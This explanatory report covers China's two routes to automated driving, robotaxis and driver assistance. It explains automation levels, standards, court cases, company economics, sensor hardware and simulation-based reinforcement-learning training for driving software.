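# Robotaxis and driver assistance in China: the two routes to automated driving and how to judge their maturity

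## Automation levels and the companies involved

Chinese companies are automating driving along two routes. Carmakers sell driver assistance, sensors and software that steer, brake and change lanes in a private car while the owner sits at the wheel and stays responsible. Other companies run robotaxis, which carry passengers around a limited part of a city, often with nobody in the driver's seat. Both kinds of car can cross a town without anyone touching the steering wheel, but they differ in what a human has to do when something goes wrong.

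Driver assistance is far more common than robotaxis. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had it, and 34.2 percent of models offered navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a planned route through junctions and lane changes while the driver supervises. Guo Shougang, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), gave both figures at a press conference, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of cars and the second is a share of models.

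### Who drives, who watches, who acts

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a competent person could). The usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The Chinese programmes are at Levels 2, 3 and 4, which readers can tell apart by asking three questions.

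| Level | Who drives? | Who watches the road? | Who acts when the system fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, combined driver assistance | The car steers and controls its speed; the driver supervises | The driver | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car | A person, after a request to take over |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | The car |

A Level 2 system controls steering and speed at the same time but recognises only some of what happens on a road. The driver has to notice and respond to the rest without waiting for a warning, because the system may not give one. A useful rule of thumb from the online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* is that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

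At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must still notice and respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. After the request, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds.

At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe state without human help. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but doing so only sometimes does not make them Level 4. The scale has no intermediate levels, so it does not define trade labels like "L2+".

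China's counterpart, GB/T 40429, sets the same boundaries between levels. The Standardization Administration of PRC published it as *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), and it took effect in March 2022. It is only a recommended standard, but much now depends on it. A companion standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), reserves the term "automated driving" for Level 3 and above. The draft road traffic law that China's legislature published in August 2026 similarly distinguishes cars that perform the whole driving task from cars that assist with part of it. Under the draft, a car with its automated function switched off counts as an ordinary car, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler built it using language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

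A level means little without the system's operating conditions, known as its operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed it. The Chinese standard adds a broader term that also covers the state of the vehicle and the people inside it, so an unfastened seat belt could in principle put a car outside its operating conditions. A higher level does not mean a better system. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fenced tracks closed to other traffic, while a Level 3 car on an open road in the rain faces a much harder technical problem, as SAE International points out. Levels apply to individual functions rather than whole cars. One vehicle can have Level 2 assistance for the motorway and a Level 4 function for parking itself, and its level at any moment is that of the function in use.

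### One set of roadworks

Suppose a car is travelling along a city road at 50 km/h. Around a bend, a crew has dug up the lane and put out a few cones. There is no warning sign, and the roadworks are not on the map.

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road the whole time, and to brake or steer when cones mark a hole ahead. The software may steer around the hole by itself, or it may keep driving towards it. Both outcomes are compatible with Level 2.

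When a Level 3 car approaches a coned-off hole in the road that it can't get past by itself, the system has to detect the problem and ask the person to take over early enough for them to look up from a film, take the wheel and drive round it. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in the meantime, so the system must either spot the cones from far off or slow down sharply while it waits. If the person never responds, the car may be built to stop in its lane with the hazard lights on.

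A Level 4 taxi has nobody to hand control to. When its path is blocked, it drives around the obstruction if it can. Otherwise it stops before it and contacts remote assistance, staff outside the vehicle who advise a stuck car or send someone out to it. An employee looks through the car's cameras and sends a new path, which the car drives itself. SAE International uses almost exactly this example to define remote assistance.

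The employee in that example gives advice and does not steer. Steering from a distance is remote driving, which doesn't count as automation. If a taxi relies on a remote person to take over when its system fails, it is a Level 3 vehicle on the SAE scale, even with every seat empty. Chongqing's ordinance on these vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, provides for a remote employee to take over a car through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. This doesn't show that any fleet depends on remote driving, but it is a reason to check what a fleet's remote employees actually do.

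If no help comes, or a computer fails beside the cones, the car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the action an automated car takes to reach a safe state when it cannot continue. The Standardization Administration of PRC lists the triggers for Level 4: the car is about to leave its operating conditions, the system or another part of the vehicle fails, the people aboard no longer meet the conditions, or a user asks to stop. If nobody responds to a request to take over, the car must carry out the manoeuvre automatically.

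Under SAE International's definition, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over to the kerb or by stopping in its current lane, depending on the fault and the surroundings. "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be substantial. A taxi stopped in live traffic next to a hole in the road can meet the definition and still endanger the driver behind. A sufficiently bad failure, such as the loss of both main and backup power, can rule out even this, leaving only whatever emergency stop the vehicle can make without its driving system.

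During testing, the same taxi may carry a safety operator, a trained employee who can take control. At the roadworks, this person takes the wheel. The taxi is still Level 4, because the level depends on what the designers intend the finished product to do. China's national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which four ministries announced in November 2023, requires a safety operator in the driver's seat at both levels (段, 王 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2023, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*). Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel run under separate local permits. "Fully driverless" should mean that there is no safety operator anywhere in the vehicle, front or back. Chinese rules also use the term "safety officer" for remote staff, so the safety officer for a car may not be inside it.

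### Why a smooth ride doesn't reveal the level

A little after one in the morning on 13 September 2025, a drunk man surnamed Wang drove out of his housing estate in Hangzhou, switched on his car's Level 2 system, set a destination and moved to the passenger seat. He had passed the safety test in the car's app, according to Huanqiu's news report *醉酒后自己睡觉 让辅助驾驶“自动”开车 司机构成危险驾驶罪!*, but he had also bought a device that imitates hands on the wheel. Without the device, the system would have prompted him to take over after two minutes, then slowed down and switched itself off. Instead, Huanqiu reported, the car drove for about 20 minutes with nobody in the driver's seat and then stopped in the road, where passers-by found him asleep.

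The trial court found that Wang was driving drunk, even though the car would have looked like a robotaxi to anyone watching from the pavement during those 20 minutes. The court relied on GB/T 40429, under which the human is always the driver at Levels 0 to 2. It held that leaving the driver's seat was improper driving and did not make Wang a passenger, Huanqiu reported. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court made the case a guide for courts nationwide, as reported in Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

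Another drunk driver, surnamed Duan, got much further. He fell asleep on a motorway with the assistance on, and his car travelled more than 100 kilometres, according to the motoring outlet Internet Info Agency (2026). It then stopped in a traffic lane, and the rear-end collision that followed injured several people. The system had operated for roughly an hour, assuming motorway speeds, without requiring any input from Duan. He was asleep when a driver was needed, and the system's design did not require the car to move out of the traffic lane.

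So a long drive without intervention shows that the software coped with the situations it met, but the level also concerns situations that did not arise. Road tests cannot settle the level either, because SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that the manufacturer assigns them. Similarly, a Level 4 robotaxi does not become a Level 2 car because a nervous safety operator takes the wheel five times in one trip, though five interventions would be a fair reason to doubt that it is ready.

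The owner's manual, the permit and MIIT's approval of the model are therefore the best evidence of a vehicle's automation level. In July 2025, Huanqiu reported, the head of China's traffic police told reporters that no car then on sale in the country was capable of automated driving, however "smart" its system. MIIT approved the first two Level 3 models that December, according to Xinhua.

### The companies

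The table sorts the main firms by their principal business in automated driving.

| Route | Company | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers selling assistance | BYD | Founded in 1995 to make batteries; cars since 2003 |
| | Xiaomi | Phone maker founded in 2010; first car in 2024 |
| | Li Auto | Founded in 2015 |
| | Changan | State-owned; present company formed in 1996, with roots in an arsenal of 1862 |
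| Suppliers to carmakers | Huawei | Founded in 1987; car-systems unit since 2019 |
| | Momenta | Founded in 2016 |
| Driverless specialists | Apollo Go | Robotaxi service of the search company Baidu; public rides since 2020 |
| | Pony.ai | Founded in 2016 |
| | WeRide | Founded in 2017 |
| Both routes | Xpeng | Carmaker founded in 2014; also develops robotaxis |

These categories overlap. Momenta, for example, also works on robotaxis. Huawei and Momenta sell their systems to many carmakers, so a car's brand often doesn't indicate whose software is steering it.

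### What to ask of a maturity claim

All of these companies describe their technology as advanced, and most can produce a large number to back it up. The number is easier to judge after these questions, taken in order:

1. Which level has the manufacturer assigned to the function, and on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather does it work?
2. If a person still has a duty, what exactly is it, and how does the car check that the person is fit to perform it?
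3. What does the permit allow? Testing with an employee aboard, carrying the public and charging fares with the front seats empty are different permissions.
4. How many cars run with no safety operator inside, and who did the counting?
5. Is the service safer than human drivers? Which drivers, on which roads, and what counts as a crash?
6. What happens when the system fails, in one car or in a whole fleet at once?
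7. Do the fares cover the cost of the car, the remote staff and the repairs, or is an investor paying for part of every ride?

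## Why carmakers sell assistance and specialists build driverless taxis

Private cars and driverless taxis can use much the same software, but the two businesses differ in when they earn revenue, who pays to run the car, who is responsible for a crash and how much the company has to prove before it starts. They also collect different data, which is what supporters of the two routes disagree about most.

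### When the money comes in, and who pays for the car

A carmaker earns money from driver assistance when it sells the car. A supplier has to wait until a carmaker's new model goes into production, but the wait can be short. WeRide (2025) announced that an assistance system it had developed with Bosch, the German parts maker, went from project start to production in seven months, which it called an industry record.

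Robotaxis take years to bring in much revenue. James Peng, who founded Pony.ai in 2016 and still runs it, expected them to need at least a decade of work before large-scale deployment, according to Cheng's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) reports that in 2022, the day before a big reorganisation, Peng wrote to all staff that the company's first goal was to stay alive. In 2024 robotaxis brought in $7.3 million, which was less than they had earned in 2022 and less than a tenth of Pony.ai's revenue, while its self-driving trucks earned $40.4 million. Robotaxi revenue reached $12.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the company as a whole had an operating loss of $65.7 million (Fortune, 2026).

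The owner of a private car pays for its sensors and computer, charges it, washes it and takes it to the garage. Someone else has to do these jobs for a driverless taxi, and Peng thinks carmakers and ride-hailing companies may be overlooking them. Pony.ai's annual filing, as reported by 虎嗅网, lists 481 employees in operations and 255 in deployment and production at the end of 2025, together almost as many as the 745 in research and development. The vehicles, however, have become cheaper. Pony.ai said that its seventh-generation system cost 70 percent less in hardware than the previous one and had a design life of ten years or 600,000 kilometres, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025).

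The two routes also differ in who is responsible for the driving. The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible, as the Hangzhou court held in Wang's case, although the carmaker can still face a recall or a claim over a defect. Once a robotaxi company removes the safety operator, it has no human driver who could be held responsible instead.

Carmakers had put driver assistance into most new cars before China had a mandatory safety standard for it. The first such standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It covers single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted driving, and sets minimum requirements, including for data recording and user training. A robotaxi company, by contrast, needs a local permit before it can carry passengers with the front seats empty.

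### How assistance reached a 70,000-yuan car

The share of new passenger cars in China with combined driver assistance rose from 16.2 percent in 2020 to 64.9 percent in 2025, according to MIIT figures in Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026). It passed 70 percent in 2026.

These figures count installed equipment, whether or not anyone switches it on. Huawei's published usage figures for its own system show that 97.5 percent of users were active in the first half of 2026, and that in cars with one recent version the assistance was on for 60.8 percent of the distance driven. Gasgoo points out that Huawei's customers may not be typical. Zhang Xiaoyu, chief scientist at the state-owned carmaker Changan, said that use lags behind installation across the market and attributed the gap to distrust.

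Xpeng introduced an assisted-driving system in Guangzhou in late 2022 and had extended it across most of China by February 2024, according to *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ intelligent driving into its entry level cars* (Lim, 2025). Gasgoo's *Entering the First Tier of Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026), a flattering account of a test drive in a Changan car, reports that motorway navigation spread in 2023 and that companies raced to offer it on city streets in 2024.

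Carmakers were still usually putting it in fairly expensive models, costing around 200,000 yuan, and in the second half of 2024 only a few had lowered the price threshold to 150,000, according to *How BYD's Smart Driving Feature Served as a Price Cut* (An and Zhai, 2025). BYD had limited its own system to cars above $30,000.

On 10 February 2025 BYD launched 21 models with a system called God's Eye and did not raise their prices. Most cost between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan. The cheapest was the Seagull, a small electric car with a starting price of 69,800 yuan, or about $9,555. An and Zhai wrote that only some versions of the Seagull had the system, although some reports implied that all would. Lin's *Smart Driving editions of BYD Ocean Series' 11 vehicle models hit market* is consistent with this. It describes a separate "Smart Driving edition" of the Seagull, whereas the slightly larger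 Dolphin had the system in every version.

BYD uses the name God's Eye for three quite different systems. Monika (2025) explained in *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with God's Eye* that the top one, for BYD's luxury brand Yangwang, uses three lidars (laser sensors that measure distance), while the 21 models got the basic version, God's Eye C. For the Seagull, Lin lists motorway navigation, remote control and automated valet parking, but not navigation on city streets. The motorway function is Level 2.

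Investors took the launch as bad news for other carmakers. The next day Xpeng's shares fell 9 percent and Geely's 10 percent, Lim reported. BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, predicted that within a few years the technology would be as indispensable as seat belts and airbags, according to Argus Media's *China’s BYD to add DeepSeek AI to its affordable EVs* (2025). If he is right, carmakers will find it hard to charge extra for assistance, because few buyers pay extra for a seat belt. Tesla was asking 64,000 yuan, nearly the price of a Seagull, for its most capable package, according to the machine-written digest published with An and Zhai's article. At the cheap end of the market, then, assistance earns money mainly by helping to sell the car, and a supplier has to negotiate its fee with a carmaker that is giving the feature away.

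### The gradual argument and the direct argument

Supporters of the gradual route think the mass market is also the way to Level 4. Customers pay for the sensors and computers, and their cars record difficult situations that engineers use to improve the software. Better software sells more cars, which record more situations. They expect drivers to need to intervene less and less, until the carmaker can remove the driver. By then it will have the factories and cheap parts to build robotaxis in large numbers.

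In S&P Global's *Insights on robo-taxi technology and collaboration*, Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips for assisted driving, presents robotaxis as an extension of existing car technology, which companies can reach step by step while testing on real roads. Horizon sells its chips to carmakers, so this gradual route suits it. In early 2025, Xpeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, promised "quasi-L3" ability by the middle of that year and "true L3" by the end of it, according to the digest of An and Zhai's article. Cheng calls it a mainstream view that carmakers will become leading robotaxi companies, and writes that they generally hope to follow Tesla in using one set of software for both driver assistance and robotaxis.

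Peng disagrees. He told his interviewer that China already has plenty of factories, and that a company that has never run a robotaxi service is starting almost from zero. He was scornful of carmakers' robotaxi plans, saying, "Making an announcement is always easy." Peng has a commercial interest too, and his argument favours the companies that started first.

A stronger version of the direct argument rests on engineering and follows from the definitions of the levels. If the power steering fails at 60 km/h in a Level 2 car, the driver can still turn the wheel and brake. An empty robotaxi needs backup steering, as well as backup brakes, a second power supply and a second computer. Engineers call this redundancy. A carmaker that added all of it to a 70,000-yuan hatchback would be paying for backups to do a job the driver already does, and a price war gives it a strong reason to leave them out.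 It also never has to prove that the car can reach a safe state alone, because a Level 2 system doesn't depend on that. A carmaker can therefore improve its Level 2 systems every year for ten years and still have done little of the work needed to remove the driver.

A carmaker could still do the work by designing a separate vehicle with the backups and reusing its software, much as the gradual side proposes. The direct argument is also weaker on cost. Pony.ai's seventh-generation system uses automotive-grade components, and the company developed its vehicles with Toyota, BAIC and GAC. Some of that 70 percent saving probably came from using parts and production methods the ordinary car industry had already developed. The specialists need the mass market for their hardware, even if they are right that it won't produce a driverless taxi by itself.

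### What supervised kilometres leave out

The case for the gradual route depends heavily on its advantage in data, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| | One million private cars | 3,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per car per day | 30 km | 300 km |
| Distance for the whole fleet per day | 30 million km | 0.9 million km |
| Average wait for an event that happens once in 10 million km | 8 hours | 11 days |

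If anything, the robotaxi column overstates the distance driven. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, by its own count, and at 300 km a day each one would reach the end of its 600,000 km design life in about five and a half years. Even so, the private cars cover 33 times the distance. According to Pony.ai's share prospectus of November 2024, its robotaxis had driven a total of 33.5 million km autonomously, a distance the imaginary carmaker's cars would pass in 27 hours.

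This gives the carmaker an advantage in finding rare events. If a sofa falls off a lorry once in every 10 million km, its cars will encounter three such cases a day.

But the total is 30 million km only if assistance is always on. At the 60.8 percent in Huawei's figures, it falls to about 18 million. Carmakers can also learn from recordings of people driving unaided, so distance matters somewhat less. Changan trained its system on more than 20 million segments of human driving, according to Gasgoo. If each segment covered 200 metres (another invented number), that would be 4 million km, which a million cars drive in a little over three hours. Past a certain point, a carmaker has far more driving data than it can use, and the hard part is selecting what is useful.

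The larger problem is that when the driver steps in, the recording doesn't show what the software would have done. If a cyclist wobbles and the driver brakes, for example, the software might have braked half a second later or hit the cyclist. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator and let the software carry on, but then the simulated cyclist has to react to a car that is no longer doing what the real one did.

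Lou Tiancheng, Pony.ai's co-founder and chief technology officer, makes a related objection. In a newspaper article summarised in Benzinga's *Pony AI Founder Says Launching Robotaxis Becoming Easier*, Lou argued that the industry overestimated what simulation, computing power and fixed datasets could solve, because a self-driving car changes how nearby drivers and cyclists behave. Lou's remedy, in *Why world models must do more than simulate*, is a training environment that reflects how traffic actually responds. The objection applies most to recordings of human driving. It applies less to kilometres driven with assistance on, because other road users react to the software until the driver takes over.

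Drivers also choose when to use the system. Gasgoo found on social media and owners' forums that some owners hesitate to switch it on at night, in rain or fog, or among bicycles and scooters. The data from assisted driving will therefore overrepresent easy driving. A robotaxi company chooses its service area, but within that area the car has to take the trips that passengers book.

A supervised car never has to find a safe place to stop after its computer fails, or wait for remote assistance with a passenger in the back. A million such cars could run for a year without producing an example of either. If they had very few crashes in that year, the record would be good evidence about drivers and software working together, but weak evidence about the software alone.

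The robotaxi companies' totals need the same scrutiny. Of Pony.ai's 33.5 million km, only 3.9 million, or about 12 percent, were driverless. The rest were presumably supervised too, by trained safety operators instead of car owners. A company that cites its "autonomous" distance as evidence for removing the driver should also report how much of that distance was driverless.

### Two specialists that tried selling assistance

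虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai opened a unit in 2023 to turn its Level 4 technology into assistance systems that carmakers would fit at the factory, and closed the business in the third quarter of 2024, partly because its partners' car models never reached mass production.

Peng, by contrast, told his interviewer that the company had quickly concluded the business would have low margins, because the technical barrier to entry was low, carmakers held the bargaining power and suppliers easily fell into price wars. The two accounts are compatible, though the first describes a business that failed to develop and Peng's describes a decision to leave it. In neither account was the software the problem. A supplier can deliver a working system and still earn very little if the carmaker cancels the model or the car doesn't sell.

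WeRide has done better so far. The system it built with Bosch went into production in November 2025, and its results for that year also list the carmakers Chery and GAC as customers. Deliveries of its current system, WRD 3.0, reached about 30,000 in the second quarter of 2026, with contracts covering more than 30 models, according to Pulse 2.0's *WeRide*. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a cumulative total of more than 100,000 by the end of September and ten new production contracts in three months. WeRide calls this business "L2++/L3", which makes it sound more automated than it is. Pulse 2.0 describes the production contracts as "L2++", which is Level 2 on the SAE scale, and the Level 3 part as a single proof-of-concept project.

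It is hard to tell how good a business this is. Pulse 2.0 reported that second-quarter revenue from it had grown by about 2,594 percent in a year, a rate that mostly reflects how small it had been. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) notes that WeRide did not disclose the amount for the third quarter. The company did say that assistance had helped to raise its gross margin to 43 percent, which seems to conflict with Peng's view that the work pays badly. Peng could still be right, because that margin covers the whole company, including its fast-growing overseas robotaxi business, and leaves out research and development costs.

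WeRide's experience gives more reason than Pony.ai's to think that skills transfer from Level 4 driving to driver assistance. 新快报's *文远知行Q3季度营收3.2亿元创新高，海外占比近半* (2026) reports that WeRide's assistance technology shares its origins with its Level 4 system, and seven months from project to production would be hard to explain if the engineers had started from nothing. But WeRide's partner, Bosch, also had long experience of selling to carmakers, and WeRide reached production when most new cars already had assistance. Pony.ai left the business before BYD's launch made the feature common in cheap cars. Two companies are too few to show how much of the difference came from the partner, the timing or luck.

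Both companies were moving from Level 4 to Level 2, where a human driver handles whatever the software misses. The argument for reaching driverless cars gradually depends on the same skills transferring from Level 2 to Level 4, without a driver as backup. Xpeng and Momenta, which sell driver assistance and are also developing robotaxis, are attempting this.

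## How the two kinds of system are built

Whether driver-assistance software can be developed to run a driverless taxi depends partly on how each kind of car is built. Both have to do the same work at a junction, so one difficult turn is a good way to compare them.

A car is making an unprotected left turn, which means there is no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. Traffic in China keeps to the right, so the car must cross the oncoming lanes and then the cycle lane beyond them. A van coming the other way has stopped in the junction, waiting to turn left too. Someone on an electric bicycle is riding straight on at 25 km/h behind the van, hidden from the car.

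The bicycle covers about 7 metres a second, so if it comes into view 7 metres from the point where the two paths cross, it gets there about a second later. If the car's bumper is 5 metres from that point and the car is travelling at 15 km/h, it stops in about 3.5 metres, allowing half a second to react and then hard braking. At 30 km/h it needs about 10 metres and ends up in the bicycle's path. The most important decision is therefore to slow down before any sensor has detected the bicycle, because somebody might be behind the van.

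### The turn in a Level 2 car

Xpeng's driving recordings come from seven cameras that together cover the full circle around the car at 12 frames a second, according to *X-World* (2026) by the company's GWM Team. At that rate, a bicycle travelling at about 26 km/h moves about 60 centimetres between frames.

The software first has to find the bicycle in the images and estimate where it is and how fast it is going. A camera image is flat, so the network has learned to estimate the distance. In the prediction step, the software works out that the cyclist will probably carry on and that the van may pull forward. In the planning step, it chooses whether to stop, creep or go, and settles on a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The control step turns that plan into a steering angle and brake pressure. By then new images have arrived, and the software starts again.

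The supervising driver is a weak safeguard here, because even an alert person needs roughly a second to see a hazard and brake, and a supervising driver must also notice that the car isn't braking. A sensible driver slows the car before it reaches the van.

### The turn in a robotaxi

Pony.ai's seventh-generation robotaxi has nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025*. It also has four microphones, two water sensors and a collision sensor, for a total of 34 sensors. Lidar times the echo of a laser pulse, so it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Radar measures speed directly and works better in fog. If low sun blinds a camera, lidar and radar still work.

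None of the sensors can see through the van. However, *Pony.ai Perception Stack*, an unofficial technical compilation by kvynlim, lists four lidars on the roof and five short-range ones around the body to cover blind spots. A sensor near the front bumper is a couple of metres ahead of the driver's seat, so it gets its first view past the van slightly before a person in that seat would. At 15 km/h, the car travels two metres in about half a second.

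After that, the robotaxi goes through the same prediction, planning and control as the private car. The big difference is in how it handles a failure. If the main computer fails halfway across the oncoming lanes, for example, a separate controller takes over, keeps basic obstacle detection running and brings the car to a stop, according to kvynlim. The car may stop right in front of oncoming traffic, but that is still better than continuing to move without detecting obstacles.

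A driverless car needs backup steering, brakes and power as well as a backup controller, which can't stop the car if the brakes have lost power. A list of sensors doesn't show whether the car has these backups. *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) says the car's several lidars give it more redundancy than carmakers' assistance systems have, but this redundancy covers only sensing. It is more useful to ask a robotaxi company which single failures would leave its car unable to steer or stop.

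| | Xpeng private car | Pony.ai seventh-generation robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 7 in the published recordings | 14 |
| Lidars | None in the published recordings | 9 |
| Radars | None in the published recordings | 4 |
| Computing power | More than 2,200 TOPS advertised for the G7 Ultra in 2025 | 1,016 TOPS |
| If the main computer fails | The driver takes over | A backup controller stops the car |
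| If powered steering or braking fails | The driver turns the wheel and presses the pedal | The car needs automatic backups |

TOPS means trillions of simple operations a second. Pony.ai reaches its total with four of Nvidia's Orin chips and has announced a successor that uses the newer Thor chip, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*. By this measure, the family car has more computing power than the driverless taxi. But chip makers count operations in different ways, and a high TOPS figure doesn't mean the car has a backup computer that can take over if the first one fails.

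### What the hardware costs

Most of Pony.ai's published cost figures are percentages. According to The Robot Report, the computing unit costs 80 percent less than in the previous generation, and the solid-state lidar (which has no spinning parts) costs 68 percent less. The finance chief repeated the figure for the whole kit, a 70 percent reduction, to Chen and Lu in *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*. None of these percentages can be converted to a price in yuan without the previous generation's prices.

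At the 2026 Beijing motor show, Pony.ai said the 2027 version of its Gen-7 robotaxi will cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000), including the self-driving kit, according to *Pony.ai Cuts Gen-7 Robotaxi Cost Below RMB230,000*. Spread over the car's design life of 600,000 km, that is roughly 0.4 yuan per kilometre, excluding charging, cleaning and insurance.

In April 2025 James Peng told reporters that Pony.ai's robotaxis cost 20 to 30 percent less than those of Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, but gave no exact figures. TechNode (2025) put the production cost of a Waymo at between $100,000 and $200,000. Together these figures imply that a Pony.ai car cost $70,000 to $160,000, at least twice the price announced a year later. Costs may have fallen sharply in that year, or Peng may have been comparing something other than the whole vehicle.

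### Modules, single networks and language models

For most of the past decade, engineers built driving software in modules. One module detects a bicycle, a second predicts where it will go, and a third plans the car's path, often with hand-written rules such as "leave 1.5 metres beside a cyclist". Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's driving group, blames this design for much of the industry's difficulty in expanding. Wang argued in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) that errors compound from one module to the next. If the first module fails to detect a bicycle behind a van, the third won't plan a path around it.

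An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a network that takes in sensor data and puts out driving actions. Engineers usually train it first by imitation, on recordings of human drivers. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of training by imitation alone. The network may learn the wrong cause for an action, for example slowing because the car was already slowing rather than because of a bicycle. Small errors also add up. Human drivers seldom drift half a metre out of position in the middle of a junction, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

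End-to-end systems are also harder to inspect. In a modular system, engineers can test the bicycle detector by itself and count how many bicycles it misses. *X-World* points out that with a single network, they mostly have to judge the driving as a whole. A company that gives up modules for smoother driving therefore needs a better way to test the whole system, which is one reason Baidu and Xpeng have put so much work into simulators.

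*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to propose paths and another to score them. The first starts from random noise and refines it into several possible paths, such as waiting behind the van, creeping forward, or going. The second scores each path from 0 to 1 by how well the drive is likely to turn out. The highest-scoring path goes to a conventional controller, which looks for steering and acceleration commands that follow it closely without being harsh. Engineers can have the first network generate more candidate paths without retraining anything. Both of the group's papers come from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chip company Horizon Robotics.

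A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end system that has learned from text as well as images. Developers hope its general knowledge will help where driving examples are scarce, such as with a handwritten diversion sign. Xpeng sells its second-generation VLA in ordinary cars as driver assistance. *X-Mind* (2026), a paper by researchers including an intern at Xpeng, replaces written reasoning with predicted images of what is about to happen, which the model uses to decide what to do.

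These designs don't correspond to the automation levels. Xpeng's VLA is supervised assistance, while Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is moving to end-to-end driving too. According to the headline of *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026), about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis were running a new architecture in early November 2026. Wang told Lucia (*Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, 2026) that virtual testing helps catch problems before the company deploys these less predictable models at scale.

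### Training in a simulated city

Imitation can teach a car to drive about as well as the people in the recordings. Reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score, could in principle take it further. According to *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026), Pony.ai's Lou Tiancheng describes the company's PonyWorld system this way, saying that early training gives the car basic skills and practice in simulation takes it beyond human data. Pony.ai repeats the claim in its results for the third quarter of 2026 but gives no measurements to support it. RAD is a better example of how such training works because Gao and colleagues published the details.

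They began with 2,000 hours of expert driving and picked out 4,305 short clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They rebuilt each clip as a three-dimensional scene using Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft coloured blobs. A computer can render the blobs from any nearby viewpoint, so the simulated car's cameras still get a picture when it leaves the recorded path. They trained on 3,968 scenes and kept 337 for testing.

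The network that does the driving, called the policy, then takes the wheel. It looks at the rendered images and chooses steering and speed for the next half second. A simple formula moves the car:

change in heading = speed ÷ wheelbase × tan(steering angle) × time

A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, moving at 15 km/h with its front wheels turned 20 degrees, changes direction by about 16 degrees in half a second. At that rate, the whole left turn takes about three seconds, or six decisions. After each decision, the simulator renders new images from the car's new position.

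RAD has four penalties: for hitting something that moves, for hitting something that doesn't, for straying too far from the expert's path, and for pointing too far away from the expert's direction. Any of them ends the attempt. If the car hits the bicycle, though, the last decision is rarely the one to blame, because by then it was too late. The method therefore passes the penalty back to earlier decisions:

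A(t) = δ(t) + kδ(t+1) + k²δ(t+2) + …

Here A(t) is the credit or blame for the decision at step t. Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the network's forecast, and k is a number below 1. If k is 0.9 (an invented value) and the crash counts as −1, the decision four steps earlier gets about −0.66. That decision came two seconds before the crash, when the car could still have slowed down for the van.

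The update makes penalized actions less likely and rewarded ones more likely, and limits how far one round of training can shift those probabilities. RAD mixes these updates with ordinary imitation so that the car doesn't develop a strange driving style. Four rounds of reinforcement to one of imitation worked best. At that ratio the policy crashed in 30 of the 337 test scenes (8.9 percent), compared with 77 for imitation alone and 91 for the best of three rival systems. In one of the paper's examples, the policy trained with both methods handles an unprotected left turn better than the imitation-only one.

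The team chose the 337 scenes for their danger, so the 30 crashes don't show how often the car would crash in ordinary driving. A more serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a simulated driver behind the car won't brake when it brakes. RAD treats a collision from behind as a reason to accelerate, so a policy that stops correctly for the bicycle could be penalized when the car behind hits it, and learn to stop less.

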